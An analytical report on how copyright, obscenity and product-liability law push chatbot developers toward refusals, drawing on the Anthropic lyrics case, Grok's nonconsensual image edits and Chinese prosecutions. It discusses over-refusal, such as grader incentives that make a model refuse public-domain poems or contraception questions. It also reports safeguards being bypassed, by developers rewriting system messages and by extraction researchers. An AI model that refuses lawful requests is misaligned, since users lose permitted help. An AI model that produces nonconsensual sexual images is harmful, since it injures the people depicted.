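In March 2025 Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics, because the publishers hadn't shown that they would suffer irreparable harm. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) advises that claimants may find it easier to win commitments on safeguards than a broad ban on training. If other claimants follow that advice, more lawsuits will end in promises about what models will refuse, without deciding whether the training is legal.

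Lee also dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the publishers had not shown that any users had obtained their lyrics, or that Anthropic knew or should have known about it.

The publishers tried again with an amended complaint that used Anthropic's safeguards as evidence. They alleged that Anthropic had built the safeguards because it found Claude printing lyrics, that it was notified whenever a request triggered one, and that it had studied cases in which they failed. In its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) accepted that these allegations, if true, meant Anthropic knew of specific infringements. Anthropic denied the allegations.

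A developer that monitors its safeguards learns where they fail, and a claimant can use that knowledge against it. Keeping no records avoids creating this evidence, but the developer then has more trouble improving its filters and can't show a court that they work. It could also refuse so broadly that few failures occur, but it would then refuse lawful requests too.

The publishers dropped their claims about users' infringement in April 2026, the night before Anthropic filed its main brief, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). So no court will decide in this case whether those allegations were true, but other claimants can still cite Lee's earlier ruling.

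The remaining claim is direct infringement, which requires the defendant itself to have caused the copying. Anthropic argues that the person who types the prompt causes it, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples. The publishers answer that the safeguards prove Anthropic controls what Claude outputs (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). If Lee agrees, building a safeguard would help make a developer responsible for the outputs that get through. Henderson similarly argued that shaping a model's speech could weaken a Section 230 defence.

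The publishers have been inconsistent about when Anthropic added copyright safeguards. In March 2026 they argued that Anthropic added them only after the suit, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). But in their 2025 complaint they had relied on safeguards from before the suit, and their expert had recorded Claude refusing on copyright grounds. Anthropic's account, that it had safeguards early and strengthened them later, fits the record better.

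### Where the lyrics case stands

Both sides have asked Lee for summary judgment on the main issues. At the first hearing, on 21 October 2026, the publishers' lawyer said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months, and argued that such material could crowd the market. Synthetic lyrics are new, so a filter that looks for copies of existing songs wouldn't catch them. Lee asked how Claude's ability to write them supported the claim that demand for the publishers' songs was under threat.

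The judge also said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories matter because a word-for-word copy of a song, a distorted version and a new song on the same theme raise different legal questions. She had not ruled on fair use by the end of that hearing.

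The publishers filed their second suit in January 2026, alleging that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books of lyrics and sheet music. On 4 November a judge dismissed the challenged claims but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. That headline overstates the win, because the claim about Anthropic's own alleged downloading stayed in the case. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) explains that Anthropic had challenged only the claims about outputs and the removal of copyright notices.

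### Does a model contain copies?

Two European courts ruled very differently in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German collecting society, which licenses music on behalf of its writers, sued over nine well-known German songs after ChatGPT printed much of their lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns, not texts, and that users were responsible for what they asked for. The Regional Court of Munich rejected both arguments. It held that the lyrics were present in the model's weights, that this was copying in the legal sense, and that OpenAI was responsible for the outputs. It also held that the European exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, did not cover memorised copies.

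In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability had trained outside the United Kingdom. Getty, a picture agency, argued that bringing the model into the country was like importing pirated goods. Justice Joanna Smith held that a model could be an "infringing copy" only if it had stored or reproduced the copyrighted works, and that Stable Diffusion's weights had done neither.

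| | *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich | *Getty v. Stability AI*, London |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Main evidence | ChatGPT printed the lyrics on request | The model learned from images without storing them |
| Is the model a copy? | Yes, where it has memorised a work | No |
| Outputs | OpenAI is liable | Getty dropped the claim during the trial |

The facts explain part of the difference, because the Munich court had nearly complete texts in front of it. Getty's claim about outputs ended because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images, so Getty already had what it could have won. No judge decided whether the law had required the block.

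The Munich approach makes refusal a weaker legal defence, because if the weights contain an unlawful copy of a song, refusing to output the lyrics doesn't remove it. But claimants have to prove memorisation, and the easiest way is to get the model to output the lyrics, so refusals make a claim harder to prove. German law may therefore push developers to refuse requests for lyrics as well as remove duplicates from training data and buy licences.

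The same Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the picture or the music. The court also applied American law to training in the United States, and spent 30 pages on fair use before finding against Suno. The judgment forbids outputs that closely imitate six German songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*.

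These are all first-instance decisions. The OpenAI judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it, and Getty obtained permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". In September 2026, The Freelance still treated the High Court's view as the English position.

### The first case at the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind courts in every member state, is considering its first generative AI case. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian news publisher alleges that the Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles in answers to users. Gemini answers questions about current events by retrieving web pages and writing from them, so it can reproduce an article without having memorised it.

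On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his view in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026). He considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, though he discussed them anyway. In his view, training involves copying but neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms their owners. European law requires any copyright exception to meet both conditions.

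He thought Google's outputs could infringe either by giving an answer so close to the article that the reader can skip the original or by getting past a paywall, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Anyone may still repeat facts, so a chatbot that reports the news in its own words has a good defence, and one that refuses to discuss the article at all is more cautious than the opinion requires.

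The judges have not yet ruled and don't have to follow him. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* nevertheless treats the opinion as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. If the court agrees that the training questions are hypothetical, it may leave open whether a model that has memorised a song contains a copy of it.

### Lyrics, quotations and cartoon characters

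Anthropic's instructions to Claude restricted much more than whole songs. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Simon Willison reproduced leaked instructions for answers based on web searches. Claude could include one quotation per answer, of fewer than 15 words, and could not quote lyrics in any form, even from a page it was reading. Claude was also never to admit to copyright infringement, so Anthropic almost certainly had a legal motive. The instructions became public less than five months after the lyric agreement, but the timing doesn't prove that the agreement caused them.

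No American statute sets a word limit for quotation, because fair use depends on the circumstances. German law generally requires upload platforms such as YouTube to presume that certain small extracts are lawful, including up to 160 characters of text, or roughly 25 to 30 English words. The rule doesn't apply to chatbots, but it suggests that a limit of 14 words is strict.

Contracts can also give customers a reason to keep filters on. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend business customers if someone sues them over the output of its AI products, provided they use the filters it supplies. A customer who turns off a filter to quote old poetry could lose that protection for all other output too.

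Characters are harder to filter than text. He, Huang and colleagues, in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), found that image generators would draw Nintendo's Mario when given only the words "videogame" and "plumber". Blocking the name is therefore not enough, and it would be unreasonable to block every request for a plumber. The developer has to check the finished image and decide how much resemblance to allow.

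OpenAI changed its approach to characters within days of launching Sora 2, its video generator, on 30 September 2025. At first, rightsholders had to ask OpenAI to keep their characters out, and users quickly filled the app with SpongeBob and Pikachu. On 3 October chief executive Sam Altman announced that rightsholders would get more detailed control, similar to the opt-in system for people's faces. He said OpenAI had been listening to rightsholders, among others. Users soon complained that Sora was refusing prompts because of their similarity to "third-party content". No court had ruled on Sora, although Disney and Universal were already suing the image generator Midjourney, arguing that a company able to block nudity could also block their characters. That December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, which meant some of the refusals could end without a court ruling.

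### Tests on old and new texts

Over-refusals are easiest to identify when the work is out of copyright. In the United States, anything published before 1931 is now free to copy. In Britain and the EU, copyright normally ends 70 years after the author's death, so the same book can have a different status in each place. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, for example, has been free to copy in Britain since 2021 because he died in 1950, but it remains in copyright in the United States until 2045.

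In *LLMs and Memorization* (2024), Mueller, Görge and colleagues asked popular chatbots for passages from copyrighted and public-domain books. They counted matches longer than 160 characters as possible infringements and, when a model didn't reproduce the text, recorded whether it refused or made something up. A well-aimed safeguard would block only the copyrighted passages. The models differed enormously in how often they reproduced copyrighted text and in how well they distinguished it from public-domain text. *SHIELD* (2024), by Liu, Sun and colleagues, also tested both kinds of text and found that models could reproduce copyrighted passages while restricting public-domain ones. It proposed a defence that looks up a work's copyright status on the web before the model answers.

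Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models they tested. The 2026 extraction study included two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced both almost completely, along with two copyrighted novels, after the researchers got past its refusals. Because the researchers bypassed those refusals, the test doesn't show whether an ordinary reader who asked for a chapter of *Frankenstein* would get one. Nobody seems to have published a paired comparison of refusals on the leading models of late 2026.

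A simple error in training could produce such refusals. Suppose a grader penalises an infringing recital ten times as heavily as a needless refusal. The model then scores better by refusing whenever the chance of infringement is above about 9%, so it would refuse to print an old poem that it is 90% sure is out of copyright. *SHIELD* proposed looking up the date of publication, which would usually show whether the poem is still protected. A chatbot with web search can do that in seconds.

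### What users lose and what owners protect

Some lawful uses require copyrighted words. A critic may have to quote a verse to discuss it, and a parody must usually echo the original so that people recognise the target. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that the rap group 2 Live Crew's commercial parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use, even though it borrowed the song's opening line and bass riff. British and German law also have exceptions for quotation and parody. A rule against lyrics in any form prevents a chatbot from helping the critic with the quotation, and a strict reading of "derivative works" would rule out the parody too.

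Rightsholders have a good case that chatbots should refuse to print whole songs. Websites can license lyrics from publishers, and a chatbot that printed them without paying would undercut the sites that pay. A chatbot also can't easily tell a critic from someone who asks for one verse at a time until they have the whole song. Anthropic itself told the court in 2024 that normal people wouldn't use Claude to find lyrics, because they could get them more quickly from a web browser. If so, users lose little when Claude declines to print a song.

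That argument is much weaker for a single line in an essay and doesn't apply to works out of copyright. The publishers' argument about synthetic lyrics raises a bigger problem. If a court accepted that new AI-written songs unlawfully harm the market for old ones, the safest response for AI companies might be to stop models from writing songs at all, including songs that copy nobody's words.

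## Obscenity and sexual content

American juries decide what is obscene only after someone has published it, and juries in different places can disagree. An obscenity filter therefore has no list to check outputs against, as a lyrics filter does with the words of known songs. Most sexual writing and pictures made for adults are lawful in the United States, but OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse explicit erotica, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran a chatbot that would edit photographs of strangers to show them in bikinis.

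### The Miller test

In *Miller v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of Marvin Miller, who had posted unrequested brochures for adult books. Some reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager opened them with his mother. The Court held that a work is obscene only if all of these are true:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, shameful or unhealthy) interest in sex.
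- It shows or describes sexual conduct, of a kind that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Jurors apply their own community's standards when deciding whether material is prurient and offensive. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that people in Maine or Mississippi need not accept what Las Vegas or New York tolerates. In another case decided that day, the Court held that words alone can be obscene.

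This creates a problem for a service that operates nationally. In the 1990s, Robert and Carleen Thomas ran a members-only computer bulletin board from California. A postal inspector in Memphis joined it and downloaded pictures, and a Tennessee jury convicted the couple. A federal appeal court upheld the convictions in 1996, reasoning that the couple could have turned away members from places with stricter standards. The Ninth Circuit has since adopted a national standard for obscenity on the internet, but the appeal court for Florida and its neighbours declined to follow it.

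A cautious lawyer might worry about the strictest community instead of the average one. Suppose, for example, that a jury in each of the 94 federal court districts had a 1% chance of finding a story obscene. If their views were independent, there would be a 1 − 0.99⁹⁴, or about 61%, chance that at least one would do so. The real risk is much lower, because juries' views overlap and prosecutors rarely bring cases over material that involves only consenting adults. Judges can also overrule a jury, as the Supreme Court did in 1974 when it reversed a Georgia conviction for showing the mainstream film *Carnal Knowledge*.

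With chatbots, nobody knows whether the "work as a whole" is one reply or the entire conversation. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew the general character of the material. A developer whose model occasionally wrote something explicit despite its training would have a good defense on that point, but one that sold an "adult mode" would not. Section 230 wouldn't help either developer, because it doesn't apply to federal crimes. Obscenity law therefore gives developers much more reason to avoid selling adult products than to prevent occasional lapses.

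### Content that is clearly illegal

A developer can know that its model must not make sexual images of children without predicting what a jury would find offensive. US federal law bans both sexual images of real children and computer-made images that look like them. In Britain, possessing such an image is a crime whether or not it is artificial, according to the communications regulator Ofcom (2026).

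Sexual content involving minors was the only category that OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec prohibited outright, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The model must not even translate or summarise such material when a user supplies it. The ban goes somewhat beyond settled law because it includes written fiction, which American law generally forbids only if it is obscene. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI also released a tool for detecting abuse images, along with guidance for other developers, according to *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

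Settled law can still make a safeguard hard to test. An American researcher who got a model to produce an illegal image might commit the crime the safeguard was meant to prevent. In November 2025 British ministers proposed an exemption for authorised testers. Without one, a developer can't easily measure where its model's limits lie, which is a reason to make the model refuse more broadly.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable adult without their consent, or of an identifiable child, whether the picture is real or computer-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the picture shows an adult and three if it shows a child. For a computer-made picture of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. Since May 2026, platforms have had to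 remove these pictures within 48 hours of a valid request.

The Act has two gaps that matter for chatbots. It covers publishing, so a chatbot that gives a picture only to the person who asked for it may not violate it. It covers pictures of nudity and sexual acts, but not pictures of people in swimwear.

### Age checks

Texas requires a commercial website to check visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and "harmful to minors". That phrase roughly means the Miller test applied to a child, so it covers a lot of material that adults may lawfully see. The Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, sued to block the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

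The main question in the case was how strictly judges should examine the law. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that Texas may keep this material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. The state therefore had to show only that the law served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for the strictest test, because the law directly burdened adults seeking material they had a right to see.

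It is unclear how to apply the one-third threshold to a chatbot, which has no fixed stock of material to count. A general assistant used mainly for work and homework would probably fall well below it. The ruling gives the makers of specialised erotic chatbots a strong reason to check users' ages, but it doesn't give anyone a legal reason to refuse adults.

British rules depend on the medium. A chatbot that can generate pornographic images must use age checks, but this duty doesn't cover text-only output. Ofcom enforces the duty against ordinary pornography sites, and in September 2026 it fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering an information request. England also has an older obscenity law against material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. That wording is as vague as Miller's, but prosecutors seldom use the law against writing.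 A well-known prosecution over a violent sexual story about the pop group Girls Aloud failed in 2009.

### OpenAI and erotica for adults

OpenAI has considered allowing erotica since May 2024, when the first Model Spec barred models from producing sexual content but added that the company was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content in age-appropriate contexts. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI reported that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to provide one while still refusing sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

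The 2025 rule forbids erotica except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other appropriate contexts. If a user asks for a steamy story, the model should write it without the explicit part. Refusing to explain what physically happens during sex would break the rule. The model may also translate explicit text that the user provides.

The rule is far stricter than the Miller test, though its exceptions resemble the serious-value part of that test, which might suggest that lawyers shaped them. An explicit story about two adults on a train is usually lawful in the United States even if it has no literary merit, because a jury must also find it prurient and patently offensive before it counts as obscene.

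In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about users' mental health and now had better tools to protect them. Many people objected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, reported that Altman defended the decision, partly by comparing it with age limits for films.

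The launch then slipped to the first quarter of 2026. In March the company postponed it again, saying it was prioritizing the model's intelligence and personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026). TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reported that the company later put the feature on hold indefinitely to concentrate on other products, which was also its reason for closing its Sora video app. In September 2026 the feature had no launch date and the old restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Mowshowitz judged the Model Spec of October 2026 similar in practice to its predecessor, which suggests that OpenAI had not reversed the rule.

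### Why OpenAI still refuses

OpenAI's public explanations concern mental health, age checks and product priorities, not obscenity law. American law doesn't seem to require the refusal either, because Grok offers a "Spicy" mode under the same Miller test.

Concern for minors has better support. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that advisers warned the company about unhealthy emotional attachment and about failed age checks that could expose millions of minors to explicit content. This is an AI-generated summary, so it deserves less weight than OpenAI's own statements, but the scale is plausible. An age check that wrongly passed 5% of 20 million minors would let a million through. The concern is also partly legal, because families had begun to sue OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers.

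Payment companies can also discourage platforms from hosting adult content. In July 2025, the game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games under pressure from payment firms. There is no public evidence that such firms pressured OpenAI. Apple bars apps with pornographic descriptions from its store, but that can't fully explain OpenAI's rule, which also applies in the API, where no app store is involved.

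Concern for its reputation probably influences OpenAI too, given the reaction in October 2025, though the company hasn't cited this as a reason for the delays. No known ruling, settlement or threat over erotica led to the original rule, so precedent lock-in doesn't explain why the rule lasted so long.

### Grok and pictures of real people

Around New Year 2026, users of X replied to other people's photographs asking Grok to change the clothes, and Grok posted the edited pictures publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, it found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those were of people presenting as women. There were also reports of sexualised images of children.

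Regulators reacted within days. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. A photograph in Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) shows that Malaysia's nationwide restriction on Grok took effect the same day. The European Commission and Britain's data protection regulator soon opened their own investigations. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over fake sexualised pictures of her, arguing that Grok was an unsafe product.

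X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, which critics called "monetizing abuse". In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block covered all users, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*.

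A block that follows each country's law protects people only if the company reads the law correctly and the block works. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised pictures when users explicitly said that the people in them had not consented. The block did not protect people in countries without a suitable law.

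By October 2026 Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X had fixed a flaw that let some unverified accounts see pornography, so Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding. Ofcom was still examining whether X did enough to protect people from illegal content. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

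The British investigation also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces. The Act covers search services, publishers of pornography and services where users share content with one another. It covers a picture that Grok posts on X because other users can see it. When the standalone Grok app makes the same picture for one person without searching the web, the Act generally applies only if the picture is pornographic, and even then it requires only age checks. Ofcom said in February 2026 that it therefore couldn't investigate the standalone app's creation of illegal images. Since 6 February, however, it has been a crime in Britain for a user to create or request an intimate image of someone without that person's consent.

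As the economic models predict, a company may take too little care when its victims rarely sue. A permissive image tool attracts subscribers, while someone in an edited photograph often can't afford a lawsuit and can't opt out by leaving the service. We don't know whether xAI reasoned this way, but Musk publicly called the British threats "any excuse for censorship".

### Prison sentences in China

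China bans pornography for adults as well as children, so a developer can't make an erotic chatbot lawful by checking ages. In 2023 two developers launched Alien Chat, a companion app built on a foreign language model. They rewrote its system message to get around the model's limits on sexual content. Police arrested them in April 2024 after users complained, and the app shut down.

By then it had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $500,000), according to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Investigators sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying customers and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene. Of those customers, 141 had at least one obscene chat. Counting individual chats is very different from the Miller test, which requires judging a work as a whole.

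In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Both appealed. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the appeal court adjourned the case in January 2026 because of its technical complexity. In a final ruling on 3 December 2026, the court upheld the sentences but changed the offence from "producing" obscene material for profit to "producing and disseminating" it.

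The authorities had disagreed about this from the start. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (刘, 2026) reports that police detained one of the men for producing obscene material, prosecutors charged him with disseminating it, and the trial court went back to producing. Under a charge of producing, the developer is the maker of what the model writes, much as the Munich court treated Google's summaries as Google's own words, whereas under a charge of disseminating, the developer is more like a distributor.

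A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, also chose "producing" in a separate case. The six defendants, led by a programmer from a large games company, had bypassed a model's safeguards to sell erotic chats and pictures. The service made more than 370,000 still images but took in only $24,000, according to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a system the defendants had built and controlled. It imposed sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

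Anthropic makes a similar argument about users in the American lyrics case, and the judge has not yet ruled on it. The facts in the two Chinese cases were unusually strong because the defendants had deliberately removed a model's existing limits. A company whose safeguards occasionally fail would have a better defence. The rulings still give Chinese developers a powerful reason not to loosen refusals that came with a model, even if they block some lawful romance. The judge in Yuyao suggested that courts should allow for how easily AI inflates the number of images, and should distinguish private chats from public distribution, but as factors in sentencing.

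### Which refusals the law requires

| Request | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual image of a child | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| A nude picture of a real adult who has not consented | Publishing it is a crime; making it may be, depending on the state | Creating or requesting it is a crime | Illegal |
| A stranger's photograph edited to show them in a bikini | Generally outside the Take It Down Act, though state law may apply | May be a crime, depending on what the picture shows | May violate the person's right to control their likeness |
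| An explicit story about invented adults, for an adult | Lawful unless a jury finds it obscene | Almost always lawful | A crime if the developer supplies it for profit |
| A question about contraception | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

The law clearly requires a model to refuse to make sexual images of children. It is nearly as clear about nude images of real adults made without their consent, although in the United States the developer's liability may depend on whether it published the image or only gave it to a user. Refusing does little harm in either case, because few people have a good reason to ask.

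The law may require a model to refuse to edit a photograph to show the person in a bikini. A holidaymaker might want to edit their own photograph this way, but the model can't tell from the picture whether the person in it has agreed. Users of X have often abused such a tool. A developer could reasonably refuse to make these edits to strangers' photographs in every country, without waiting for each one to settle whether the law requires it.

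No law in these three countries requires a chatbot to refuse a question about contraception, so refusing one is over-refusal. The explicit story is harder to classify because a jury somewhere in the United States might find it obscene, but the chance is small, and bookshops accept the same risk with erotic novels. OpenAI's refusal to write it for adults therefore goes well beyond what American or British law normally requires. China's ban can't justify the refusal, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there.

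## Product liability: dangerous advice and vulnerable users

In product liability cases the injured person is usually the user, who followed a chatbot's advice or came to depend on it, whereas defamation and copyright law mostly protect people outside the conversation. Dozens of people have sued OpenAI on this basis, many of them parents of users who died. Since the suits began, developers have changed how their chatbots treat teenagers and people in distress, although no appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's words can be a defective product.

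### Design, warnings and carelessness

Plaintiffs usually combine product liability claims with negligence claims, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The product liability claims are of two kinds, both forms of strict liability.

A product has a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous even when made exactly as planned. Some courts ask whether it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh its risks against its benefits, and most of these require the claimant to identify a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. California requires less of claimants. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

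Failure to warn means that the seller did not warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. A judge decides whether the duty exists and can dismiss the case if it does not.

| Claim | What a family might allege | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The chatbot kept up an intimate conversation with a child in crisis | Detecting the crisis and changing the reply |
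| Failure to warn | Nobody told parents that safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Telling them |
| Negligence | The company released the model after too little testing | Testing it for longer |

Only the first of these fixes necessarily changes what a model will say.

### The mushroom guide

In 1988 two mushroom collectors relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to tell safe species from poisonous ones. They ate what they had picked, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher for selling a defective product and for negligently failing to check it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected both claims.

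The judges held that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas. They refused to make publishers investigate the accuracy of what they print. They reasoned that fear of lawsuits would deter people from writing about any activity that might lead to an injury, such as felling trees or keeping bees.

*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for the free-speech group FIRE, traces this reasoning through other media. Courts refused to hold the makers of Dungeons & Dragons liable for a player's suicide, or CBS liable for a suicide that a family blamed on an Ozzy Osbourne song. Another family sued Netflix over the algorithm that had recommended *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide, to a vulnerable girl. The court answered that there would be no claim without the content. Plaintiffs have got further when publishing the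 material came close to taking part in a crime, as with a detailed manual for contract killers.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning leaves some room for claims about chatbots. The court accepted that aeronautical charts can be products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass, and it remarked that software that fails to produce its intended result might be one too. The publisher also hadn't written or edited the mushroom guide, whereas an AI developer trains the system that composes the answer.

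### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with role-playing characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge, let most of the suit continue, including the claims for strict liability and negligence.

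Gringras, in *Defensive AI*, cites Conway's ruling to show that an AI chatbot is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reads it more narrowly, saying that Conway treated the app as a product because the allegations concerned specific design features. The narrower reading is correct, because she accepted the claims only so far as they arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not from the ideas it expressed.

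The line between a product's features and the ideas it conveys is hard to draw for a language model. An age check is clearly a feature and a recipe is clearly an idea, but training a model to flatter users or to refuse their requests is a design choice that affects them only through the model's words.

Character.AI also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was protected speech. In July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal early. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, though *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* described the deal as not yet final. The best-known American ruling on chatbot liability is therefore one judge's view of unproved allegations, and an appeals court is unlikely to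 review it.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company reported a winning bid of more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The lawsuits came before the bankruptcy, but the timing doesn't show how much they contributed to it. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against an American company and leaves anyone with an open claim to share its remaining assets with other creditors.

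### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the later suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

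In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to rely on OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse when a user raised self-harm. The May 2024 Model Spec instead instructed it to stay in the conversation, let the user feel heard and suggest sources of help. The Raines argue that this change weakened a safeguard. OpenAI could fairly reply that a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. But if a jury sided with the Raines, developers would have a reason never to relax a written refusal rule, because the old rule would be evidence that they had known of a safer design.

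OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, blaming the boy's misuse of ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

By then others had sued. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) counts seven new product liability suits against OpenAI that month. In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases together before one judge and paused them, including any early challenges to the complaints (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The pause helps explain why there are so few rulings. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

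The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 the total stood at 33 and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service, which would mean the families have to prove negligence. None of the suits has produced a public verdict.

Even a clear answer from Judge Ethan Schulman, who is handling the coordinated cases, would be only a trial court ruling. McLaughlin (2023), another California trial judge, had already let a claim that Uber's app was a product go ahead at the earliest stage of *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*.

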